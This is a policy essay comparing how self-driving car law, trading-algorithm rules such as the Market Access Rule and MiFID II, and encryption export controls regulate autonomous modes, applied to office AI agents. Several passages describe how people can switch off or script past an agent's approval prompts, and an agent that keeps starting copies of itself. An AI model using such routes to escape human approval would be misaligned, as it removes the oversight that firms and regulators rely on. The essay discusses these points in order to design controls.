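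Tesla holds only California's most basic permit, which allows testing with a safety driver in the seat. It had not applied for any others, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. Tesla's "robotaxi" service around San Francisco is legally a chauffeur service, in which human drivers use the Level 2 software. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that in 2025 Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year in a row. The cars still carried safety drivers in October 2026, which Lambert attributes to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data it requires for systems above Level 2.

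It is debatable whether a capability trigger should also cover Tesla's customer cars. In the month he described the robotaxis as unmodified, Musk also wrote that every car leaving Tesla's factories was capable of unsupervised driving. Tesla has since certified one of those models at Level 4 in Texas. Under California's definition, the department can rely on any relevant information, including media sources and other agencies' reports, so it could consider both Musk's statement and the Texas certification.

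But the California DMV has taken the opposite view. In February 2026, three months before the Texas certification, it wrote in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that cars with these features "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles. The definition also depends on the features a car has, and the version in a customer's car may lack something the robotaxis have. A capability trigger makes it harder for a company to escape a rule by changing a label or adding a safety driver, but it requires officials to judge what the software can do, when the maker knows far more about it than they do.

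### What California added in April 2026

Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), it did so to only two companies. When robotaxis run by Cruise blocked emergency crews in 2023, officials had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

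The department can impose such a cut under regulations adopted on 28 April 2026. It can also restrict where and when vehicles run, or require a company to put a person back in the car. That last power lets a regulator change how the product is supervised without banning it.

The regulations also set conditions that companies must meet before removing the driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before applying to operate commercially. Makers of heavy trucks, which California previously excluded, must complete 500,000 miles at each stage. A maker must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

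Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the officer to confirm on the form that the autonomous technology was engaged. This is simple when the car is empty, but a Level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat whether or not the technology is engaged. Makers of Level 3 systems must therefore publish a description of the display that shows when the car is driving itself, and give it to local emergency services.

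### The UK Act, clause by clause

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closer than either American law to regulating the setting. To pass the "self-driving test" in section 1, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system that relies on a watchful driver therefore cannot pass. A vehicle can pass the test for some places and circumstances but not others.

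Sections 3 and 4 allow the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle and prescribe what the authorisation must contain. It has to identify the feature that drives the car, and for each feature it must specify:

- whether the mode is "user-in-charge", with a person in the car who can take control, or "no-user-in-charge";
- how a person engages and disengages the feature;
- the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test.

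One car might have a motorway feature in the first mode and a parking feature in the second. The authorisation must then make it possible to tell which feature, if any, is engaged at any moment. In the UK, section 44 makes the authorisation decisive in any regulatory question about whether a feature was on. If the authorisation is clear, a company would find it hard to argue after a crash that its system had technically been off.

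Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. This will typically be the manufacturer or the software developer, according to *Liability to Licensing* (2026), a guide to the Act by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Section 12 provides for licensed operators, who must detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user in charge. A robotaxi will need both an entity and an operator, so if one company develops the driving software and another runs the taxis, each has its own duties. The entity and the operator must both be of good repute and good financial standing.

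Regulators can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The Act defines an infraction as anything that would be an offence if a person had been in control, on the assumption that nobody can prove that person's state of mind. The transport secretary can therefore act on an infraction without working out what it would mean for software to drive recklessly.

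In sections 46 and 47, the UK Parliament gave the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or being unfit to drive. Users also lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised area. Anyone who claims the immunity in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which will usually require data from the car.

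Most of this is not yet in force. In February 2026 Simmons & Simmons expected most of the operational provisions to take effect in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect, and the government had not yet published one. A separate permit scheme for passenger services was due earlier, from spring 2026. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, is in force and requires insurers to compensate victims when a car crashes while driving itself. Insurers can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the government had not published the list of cars this law covers, so Britain has little experience of how well mode-based duties work.

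| | Trigger | Main duty-holder | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A commercial trip without a human driver | The authorisation holder | Written statements, a state register and public complaints |
| California | A vehicle capable of Levels 3 to 5, or designed for them | The manufacturer | Permits, test miles, a safety case and crash data |
| UK (mostly not in force) | An authorised feature, engaged in a stated mode and place | The self-driving entity, plus a licensed operator if there is no user in charge | A public register and the terms of the authorisation |

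### The moment of switching

Any law based on modes has to cover the seconds in which control passes from software to a person. The UK Act uses a "transition demand", a signal from the car that the user must take control within a set period. Where an authorisation requires a car to issue these demands, the rules must aim to ensure that any lawful user, including one with disabilities, can perceive them and has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that period, give a second alert when it ends, and respond safely if nobody takes over.

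The immunity continues until the transition period ends. After that, a user who has ignored the demand is liable for the driving, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely as required. The Act also protects users who do take over. Suppose the software approaches a junction too fast, the user takes the wheel, and a second later the car runs a red light. The user commits no offence if the software's driving caused this and the user, after taking over, drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have.

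American regulators address the same problem in their rule on crash reports. The Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, was last amended in June 2025. It requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 and above if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Manufacturers are therefore not exempt from reporting a crash if the software handed back control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before impact.

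A 2021 crash in California shows why the rule counts software that was running shortly before a crash. A test vehicle belonging to the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, a rounding error had shut down its driving system less than 2.5 seconds earlier. A rule that counted only software running at the moment of impact would have missed this crash, even though the software's failure caused it.

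The 30-second rule is deliberately broad, so it also covers a crash in which a driver switches the system off, drives for 20 seconds and then carelessly hits something. This does little harm in a reporting rule, because a report doesn't settle who was at fault, but it would be a poor rule for assigning blame. The British approach, which depends on what caused the offence, is better for that purpose but requires much more evidence.

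The public may still learn little from the reports. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described Tesla's data on a crash that killed a man in another vehicle. The data listed driver assistance as engaged but contained redactions. California requires makers of permitted autonomous vehicles to send the department their full federal crash reports, and will still require this if the federal government withdraws its order. The requirement doesn't apply to Tesla's Level 2 customer cars.

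### The case over the name "Full Self-Driving"

If a law depends on whether a person is watching, it matters what the maker has led that person to believe. From May 2021 Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California department formally accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading buyers with these claims about what the cars could do.

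An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and agreed. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in the state for 30 days each.

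The department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department confirmed that there would be no suspension.

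According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could also have complied by keeping the name and confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. But such a statement would have been strong evidence that the cars met the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, which requires permits and reports. The department therefore made Tesla choose between the marketing advantages of self-driving and the lighter regulation of driver assistance.

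Enforcement was slow and mild. Nearly five years passed between the first advertisements and the correction, and Tesla never lost a day of sales. Tesla also objected that no customer had complained. Still, the department could prove its case from Tesla's website, without inspecting any software. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has since switched to the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections.

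### A verdict that divided the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in supervised mode. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through a T-junction and into a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

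In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla blamed him alone for the crash and said it would appeal.

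The jury held McGee mainly responsible but found that Tesla had contributed through the design of the system and its warnings. Under a strict reading of Level 2, McGee would have borne all the blame because he was supervising. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. The maker of a supervised system can therefore be liable when people predictably fail to supervise. A firm that sells an office agent with an approval button might face a similar argument if it knows that customers click without reading.

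One verdict, which Tesla said it would contest, is limited evidence of how other juries would decide. The trial came six years after the crash. It also exposed a weakness in the evidence, because Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it could not find key crash data, which their expert recovered from the car's computer.

### What an office agent lacks

Laws based on modes can work for cars partly because each car already has an official identity, with a number plate and a registered owner. California also marks autonomous vehicles on their registration cards. An office agent has no comparable identity. The invoice firm could start fifty copies of its agent on Monday, let half of them pay without approval, and delete them all by Friday.

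Cars also record what they do. California requires permitted vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. A coding agent's logging may be off by default and controlled by the firm that uses the agent. Recordings help a regulator only if it receives them in full. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The department revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging.

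Self-driving regulators also have fewer companies to oversee than regulators of office agents would. In June 2026, the California State Assembly counted 36 companies that could test with a driver in the state and six that could test without one, few enough for a small team of officials to get to know. Any business can run an office agent, and its staff can often choose the mode themselves. Claude Code users, for example, can switch off nearly all approvals when starting the program, while Tesla owners cannot switch their cars to driverless operation.

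Driving is also a single task in a public place. Officials can describe the permitted roads, speeds and weather in an authorisation, and a police officer can see a car run a red light. An office agent may pay an invoice one minute and rewrite a contract the next, and nobody outside the firm sees either. A British-style authorisation might still suit a narrow agent. It could specify the feature (paying approved suppliers), the mode (no human approval), the limit (10,000 dollars) and how a person switches it on. California requires makers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside approved conditions, and a bank could similarly enforce an agent's limit by refusing any payment above it.

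The British handover rules need none of this infrastructure. If the invoice agent stops and gives the clerk forty urgent payments to approve in two minutes, the clerk is formally in control but has no real chance to check them. A law could leave responsibility with the firm until the clerk has had enough time to take over, and timestamps on each request and approval would be enough to check whether the firm allowed that time.

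## Trading algorithms: rules on the firm that sends the orders

American securities law puts the main duty on the broker that connects a trader to the exchange, and the duty is the same whether a person types the order or a program generates it. A handover period like the one in the UK's driving law would be useless on a stock exchange, because a program can send a thousand orders in a second.

### The Market Access Rule

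Only certain firms can send orders directly to an American stock exchange, and each order carries a code that identifies the broker. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers use their codes to send orders to the exchange, bypassing the broker's computers. In the riskiest version, known as "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they arrived. The broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about.

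The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

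Under the rule, a broker with market access must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker cannot rely on a hedge fund's promise to check its own orders, and the fund's traders cannot turn off the broker's checks the way a Claude Code user can turn off permission prompts with bypass mode. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand over certain regulatory checks only to a customer that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading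 for its own account. A broker may use another company's software for its checks, but it must do its own investigation of the software and keep exclusive control over it.

### How the gateway stops an order

Suppose a broker gives a hedge fund a limit of $50 million. The fund has already bought shares worth $44 million and has another $4 million of orders waiting at the exchange. Its program then sends an order for 200,000 shares at $20, worth $4 million. The broker's gateway, the software that every order must pass through, adds up the three amounts, gets $52 million and rejects the order.

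The exchange never receives an order that would take the fund over its limit. The fund can cancel a waiting order, sell some shares or ask the broker for a higher limit, but it cannot raise the limit itself.

The gateway needs only the customer's identity, the price, the quantity and the running total. Its check works the same way whether a trader or a program chose the shares, and whether the choice was clever or the result of a bug. It would still work if the fund replaced its program with an AI agent. But it would not stop a foolish order for $1 million, which is within the limit, and it would do little to stop a program that manipulated prices with many small orders.

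### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its systems split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an update to that system cost the firm more than $460 million.

The system still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. To activate the new code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

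Power Peg also no longer stopped when it had filled the parent order. It used to do so by counting the shares it had traded, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders with the flag set reached the eighth server, which sent out child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

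People were watching the system, but they did not stop it in time. Before the market opened, it had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they didn't generally review such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, gave no automatic alerts and could not block orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

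The fault lay in the deployment configuration, because one server was running different software from the rest. The SEC nonetheless pursued Knight for failing in its duty as a broker. It found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders. Because the case was about these controls, the SEC did not have to decide whether the software had acted autonomously or which employee was to blame.

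Knight settled in October 2013, 14 months after the failure, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The rule is more useful if it makes brokers install automatic blocks before anything goes wrong.

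At Knight it had not done so, although the firm had gone through the required paperwork. In 2011 its staff concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. A year later the written description of those controls was still incomplete, and the chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight also traded through its own gateway, so there was no separate broker with a reason to distrust its orders.

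*Market Access Rule*, a summary by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes how some brokers still fall short, for example by setting unreasonable credit limits, using vendors' tools without understanding them, or letting an exchange set their limits.

### Regulation AT: registering traders and opening their code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, tried to regulate the traders and their software more directly when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, the rule would have required firms that traded by algorithm through direct electronic access to register, and firms registered with the CFTC to keep their algorithms' source code where its staff could inspect it without a subpoena. It would also have required risk controls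 at the trading firm, the firm that clears its trades, and the exchange.

Trading firms, exchanges and trade associations objected. Some opposed registering firms that traded only their own money. Others thought the controls were too rigid or that the three layers would duplicate one another. Access to source code drew the angriest response, because a trading firm's code can be its most valuable secret. Brian Quintenz, one of the five CFTC commissioners, called the demand for source code "likely unconstitutional".

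In 2016 the CFTC reduced the three levels of controls to two and changed the source code provisions, but the objections continued. On 25 June 2020 it voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal, as Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) reports.

The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, set out his reasons in the Federal Register (2020). He criticised the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, because people also disrupt markets by typing the wrong number. He also argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would have "frozen in time" that year's technology. The first objection applies to any rule triggered only when no person is involved. The second applies to detailed technical rules, but it doesn't show that regulators should avoid them altogether, because an agency can update a list.

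Source code might also have been less useful to inspectors than the proposal implied. The disaster at Knight required an old function, a reused flag and a server that had missed an update, so someone who read only the new code might have found nothing wrong. A trained model is even harder to inspect this way, because its behaviour depends largely on its weights, which a person cannot read like ordinary code.

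In place of Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed three principles for futures exchanges. An exchange would need rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, would have to apply risk controls to every electronic order before it traded, and would have to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. These principles, like the Market Access Rule, do not distinguish between people and programs. They let the exchange choose its controls, provided that its choice is objectively reasonable.

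Quintenz, who supported the principles, said they codified what exchanges already did. Rostin Behnam, who voted against them, criticized them for the same reason and complained that they were "three sentences long". He also cited an episode in autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought a CFTC rule requiring message limits could have prevented the episode. Dan Berkovitz also voted against withdrawing Regulation AT, although he thought parts of it "may have been a bridge too far".

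### The EU: a human click does not end the duty

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading partly by how much humans are involved. The definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention" (quoted in Hogan Lovells, 2016). A firm could therefore try to avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by having a trader click to approve each order.

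The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) rejects that argument. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that a trader's approval doesn't change the fact that an algorithm determined part of the order. The detailed legal test supports this reading. In the UK's version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of creating, routing or executing an order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided the trader then sets the order's terms and no algorithm executes it. ESMA's guidance isn't binding, so a firm could still dispute it in court.

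Human involvement does reduce one duty. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) exempts an algorithm from testing if it only makes investment decisions and people then execute the orders by non-automated means.

A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it and set limits on the price, value and number of its orders. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm's use. The firm must record who made and who approved each material change to the software. It must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order.

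Some of these requirements address what went wrong at Knight. A designated person must review material changes before they go live, and that review might have revealed the missed server. ESMA also expects firms to check the combined size of child orders, specifically to prevent loops. The kill functionality would have helped less as the minutes passed, because it cancels waiting orders but cannot undo completed trades.

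ESMA distinguishes "soft blocks", which warn traders but let them override the warning, from "hard blocks". Firms must also have hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override or avoid by splitting a rejected order. Changing a hard block should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. By this standard, most permission prompts in coding agents are soft blocks, while an administrator's deny rule is closer to a hard block.

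A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the trading rules. The EU settles the many-hands problem by making one party responsible, much as the UK's driving law requires a licensed operator for taxis with no user in charge. This works only if the firm can get enough information from its supplier, so ESMA expects contracts to give the firm access to test records and the power to stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

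### AI in trading

MiFID II and its detailed rules on algorithmic trading apply to firms that use AI, though neither mentions it specifically. ESMA describes a common arrangement in which an AI model produces a trading signal and a conventional program turns it into orders, often with no person involved. It wants firms to account for the risks of such signals when they set their limits. It also suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

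Opinions differ on how well a firm should understand the model itself. ESMA holds that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale financial markets, expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained. It would put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. FMSB has the better argument on runaway orders, because a gateway can stop them without anyone having to explain the model. Explanations matter more when manipulation is suspected, because each order may look normal and investigators need to know what the orders were meant to achieve.

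Enforcement in the EU relies heavily on firms' own assessments. Each firm must review its trading systems every year and write a validation report. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, said it would request these reports from some firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, with AI among its priorities. A Europe-wide review in 2024, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that most firms had controls to check orders before they reached the market. But ESMA said the firms' practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

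### Which AI agents pass through a gateway

Checking orders at a gateway works in securities trading because every order has to go through a licensed broker to reach the exchange. Orders also have a standard form, with a price and quantity that software can instantly compare with a limit. The broker is legally responsible for the orders it lets through, so it has its own reason to block bad ones.

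Payments come closest to this arrangement because the invoice firm's agent cannot send money without a bank or another payment company, which can see the payee, the amount and the day's total. A counterpart to the Market Access Rule would make the bank set a limit that the firm's staff could not lift by themselves. The limit should cover the day's total as well as each payment, because under the firm's present setting a faulty agent could make a hundred payments of 9,000 dollars, or 900,000 dollars in all, without the clerk seeing any of them.

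A bank would still struggle to recognise a false invoice for 9,000 dollars from a supplier that looked genuine. It may also have less reason to check than a broker does, because the money usually belongs to the customer, whereas a broker that lets a customer exceed a credit limit puts its own capital at risk. Legislators who wanted banks to act as gateways might therefore have to make them share the loss when they failed to apply a limit.

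Other intermediaries see less of what an agent does.

| Possible gateway | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment network | Payee, amount and running total | Whether the firm really owes the money |
| Cloud account | The customer's identity, spending and use of computing power | What the agent is doing with that computing power, and any agent on the user's own machine |
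| App store | The software and the permissions it requests, before release | Each action after installation, and software from elsewhere |
| Developer's online service for its model | Requests to the model and its replies | What happens afterwards, and any copy of the model that runs elsewhere |

A cloud provider can close an account or cap its spending to limit an agent that keeps starting new copies of itself, but it could not easily tell whether those copies were sorting invoices or sending fraudulent emails. App stores could refuse agents that have no approval setting, but they would not know from this which mode a user had turned on. An autonomy certificate for a whole product has the same limitation.

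Much office work, such as editing a contract in a shared folder, passes through no gateway. An email passes through a mail provider, but no numerical limit separates a harmful promise to a customer from a useful one. Legislators could create a gateway by requiring every agent to act through a licensed service. That service would have to read a great deal of confidential work, and a fault in it could stop thousands of businesses at once.

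Large firms might ask to run their own gateways, as Knight did. An inspector could then test the block by sending a dummy payment above the limit from the agent's account and checking that it never left the firm.

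## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools

American export law already has a rule for products whose encryption can be switched on later. Encryption scrambles data so that only people with the right key can read it. If a router leaves the United States with its encryption switched off, whether the law treats it as an encryption product depends on who can switch the encryption on.

### How export controls work

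An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Commercial encryption falls under the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. For example, a machine tool that shapes car parts may also be able to shape missile parts.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on dual-use items. Its control list describes items by their technical features. A seller needs a licence, meaning permission for a particular export, to send a listed item to certain countries. For sensitive items, that can mean almost every country. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence if the sale meets set conditions.

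An end-use control can apply to any item, depending on who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) relaxed controls on chips that turn analogue signals into digital ones and removed some of them from the control list. The bureau warned that selling even those chips to Iran or Sudan might require a licence if the buyer or the use was restricted. Encryption and hacking tools are subject both to list entries, which are close to rules about the model, and to end-use controls, which are close to rules about the operator.

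Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common lists and write them into their own laws. The United States and 33 other countries approved it in July 1996, and by 2015 it had 41 members. It works by consensus, so a member that wants to correct a badly worded entry has to persuade all the others.

The official US reason for controlling encryption exports is that people abroad could use encryption to conceal hostile or criminal activities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2010). Until December 1996, the United States kept even civilian encryption products on its munitions list, alongside weapons.

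### When switched-off encryption counts

The main American entry for encryption products, 5A002.a, covers only items whose main function is computing, communications, networking or information security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives the example of a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The machine is outside the entry because its main function is selling drinks. To be covered, an item must also have encryption above a set strength, which for the most common type means a key longer than 56 bits.

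For the entry to cover an item, its encryption must also be available, which means that it is usable as shipped, someone has already activated it, or the mechanism for activating it is not secure. The entry does not cover an item whose encryption stays securely locked.

Only a lock that uses cryptographic activation has this effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* defines the term as a technique that enables an item's encryption through a mechanism the manufacturer has put in place. The mechanism must be "uniquely bound" to a single item or to one customer, who may have several items. A digitally signed certificate or a licence key based on a serial number can qualify.

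Suppose an American company makes an office router that can encrypt traffic with a 256-bit key. It sells the router to businesses under negotiated contracts, so the more lenient rules for mass-market products don't apply. Routers are among the networking products that BIS names, and 256 bits is well above the threshold, so the router's classification depends on whether the encryption is available.

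In the first version, the router ships with encryption off. The customer sends the serial number to the manufacturer, which issues a key that works only on that router. 5A002.a does not cover the router when it crosses the border, because nobody can use its encryption yet. Once the customer enters the key, the entry covers it, even though its hardware and software may not have changed.

In the second version, the router also ships with encryption off, but its settings menu has an option to enable it. The entry covers this router from the start, because the customer can turn encryption on without the manufacturer's help. It applies even if the customer never opens the menu.

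The same reasoning classifies other kinds of lock:

| How the customer turns encryption on | Inside 5A002.a when shipped? |
|---|---|
| Selects it in a menu | Yes |
| Enters a key that the manufacturer issued for that router | No |
| Enters a key that the manufacturer issued for all of this customer's routers | No |
| Enters a key that works for every customer | Yes, because the key isn't bound to an item or a customer |
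| Enters a key for that router, but a simple command bypasses the lock | Yes, because the lock isn't secure |

The second router is still easy to sell abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a licence exception called ENC lets exporters send most encryption products to most destinations once they have dealt with classification and reporting. The exception varies with the item, user, use and destination, and some sales still need a licence. But for a typical product, the two routers differ mostly in paperwork, so manufacturers' acceptance of this test is weak evidence that they would accept it where more was at stake.

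### The loophole, and the key as a controlled item

Wassenaar introduced the idea of cryptographic activation in 2010, and the first wording was too loose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) reported that the definition didn't explicitly rule out some ways for manufacturers to get around the controls. The corrections suggest what these were, though the document didn't describe them. The new text requires the activation mechanism to be uniquely bound to an item or a customer. BIS added that a manufacturer could not use one key to activate several types of item, or count an encryption upgrade to an already exported product as activation.

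Without those limits, a manufacturer could have exported thousands of locked routers as uncontrolled goods and then posted a universal key on its website the next day, allowing anyone to unlock them.

In October 2018, BIS corrected the entry again with a rule on "dormant encryption" in the Federal Register. The entry had previously covered encryption that was usable without cryptographic activation or had already been activated. The 2018 wording added encryption with an insecure activation mechanism. BIS presented both corrections as clarifications that left the scope of the controls unchanged, but it took two rewrites in eight years to state clearly when encryption counts as locked.

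The key can be a controlled item too. Otherwise the manufacturer could export a locked router, email the key a week later, and never export anything on the list. A companion entry, 5A002.b, covers a key that turns an uncontrolled product into one that 5A002.a covers. It also covers a key that adds further controlled encryption to a product already in the encryption category, for example by making more algorithms usable.

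Exporting such a key takes more steps than exporting most consumer software. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, places activation items in a more sensitive product group called "(b)(3)". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*, exporters must ask the agency to classify (b)(3) items and wait 30 days before sending them to countries outside a favoured list. Makers of most mass-market products can classify the products themselves.

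Controlling the key places the check at a point where the manufacturer deals directly with the customer. A router may pass through a distributor and a reseller before anyone installs it, and the manufacturer may not know where it ended up. When a customer asks the manufacturer for a key, the manufacturer can record what it issued.

### Applying the test to an agent's autonomous mode

No export rule treats an agent's autonomous mode like dormant encryption, so the following is an inference from the encryption rule. If legislators applied the same test to agents, a mode that any user could turn on, such as Claude Code's bypass mode, would count as part of the product even if it were off by default. A mode that only the maker could unlock, for a named customer, would not count until then.

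An employer's lock on bypass mode would not meet the encryption definition, which requires a mechanism from the manufacturer. An employer that can lock a mode can also usually unlock it. Tesla's customer cars are closer to the locked router, since only Tesla can release their driverless mode.

The invoice agent's vendor could do something similar. It would ship the agent with human approval required for every payment. A firm that wanted unattended payments would apply to the vendor, which might first check that the firm's bank enforced a daily limit. The vendor would then issue a key that worked only for that firm. One key could cover fifty copies of the agent, so nobody would have to register each copy. An inspector could use the vendor's list of keys to learn which firms were able to run the agent without approval, but not which ones were doing so on a given day.

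A lock on an AI agent's unsupervised mode would be harder to secure than a lock on encryption. A router cannot encrypt traffic until its key enables the function, but a user could get past an agent's approval prompts with a short script that answers "yes" every time. The vendor could make such a script harder to write by requiring approval through a separate phone app or a fingerprint reader. The user of a self-hosted agent with an open-weight model could delete any lock, so the agent would count as having an unsupervised mode from the day its developer released it.

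The test, like an autonomy certificate for a whole product, would not distinguish a careful firm from a reckless one. This is tolerable in a rule about what vendors may sell, because the vendor doesn't know how each buyer will behave, but it would be unfair in a rule about who pays for damage, because a court can find out how the firm used the agent.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on hacking tools initially relied on a technical description, which caused problems because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. In 2013 its members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software", defined as software designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, in order to take or change data or make the computer follow outside instructions.

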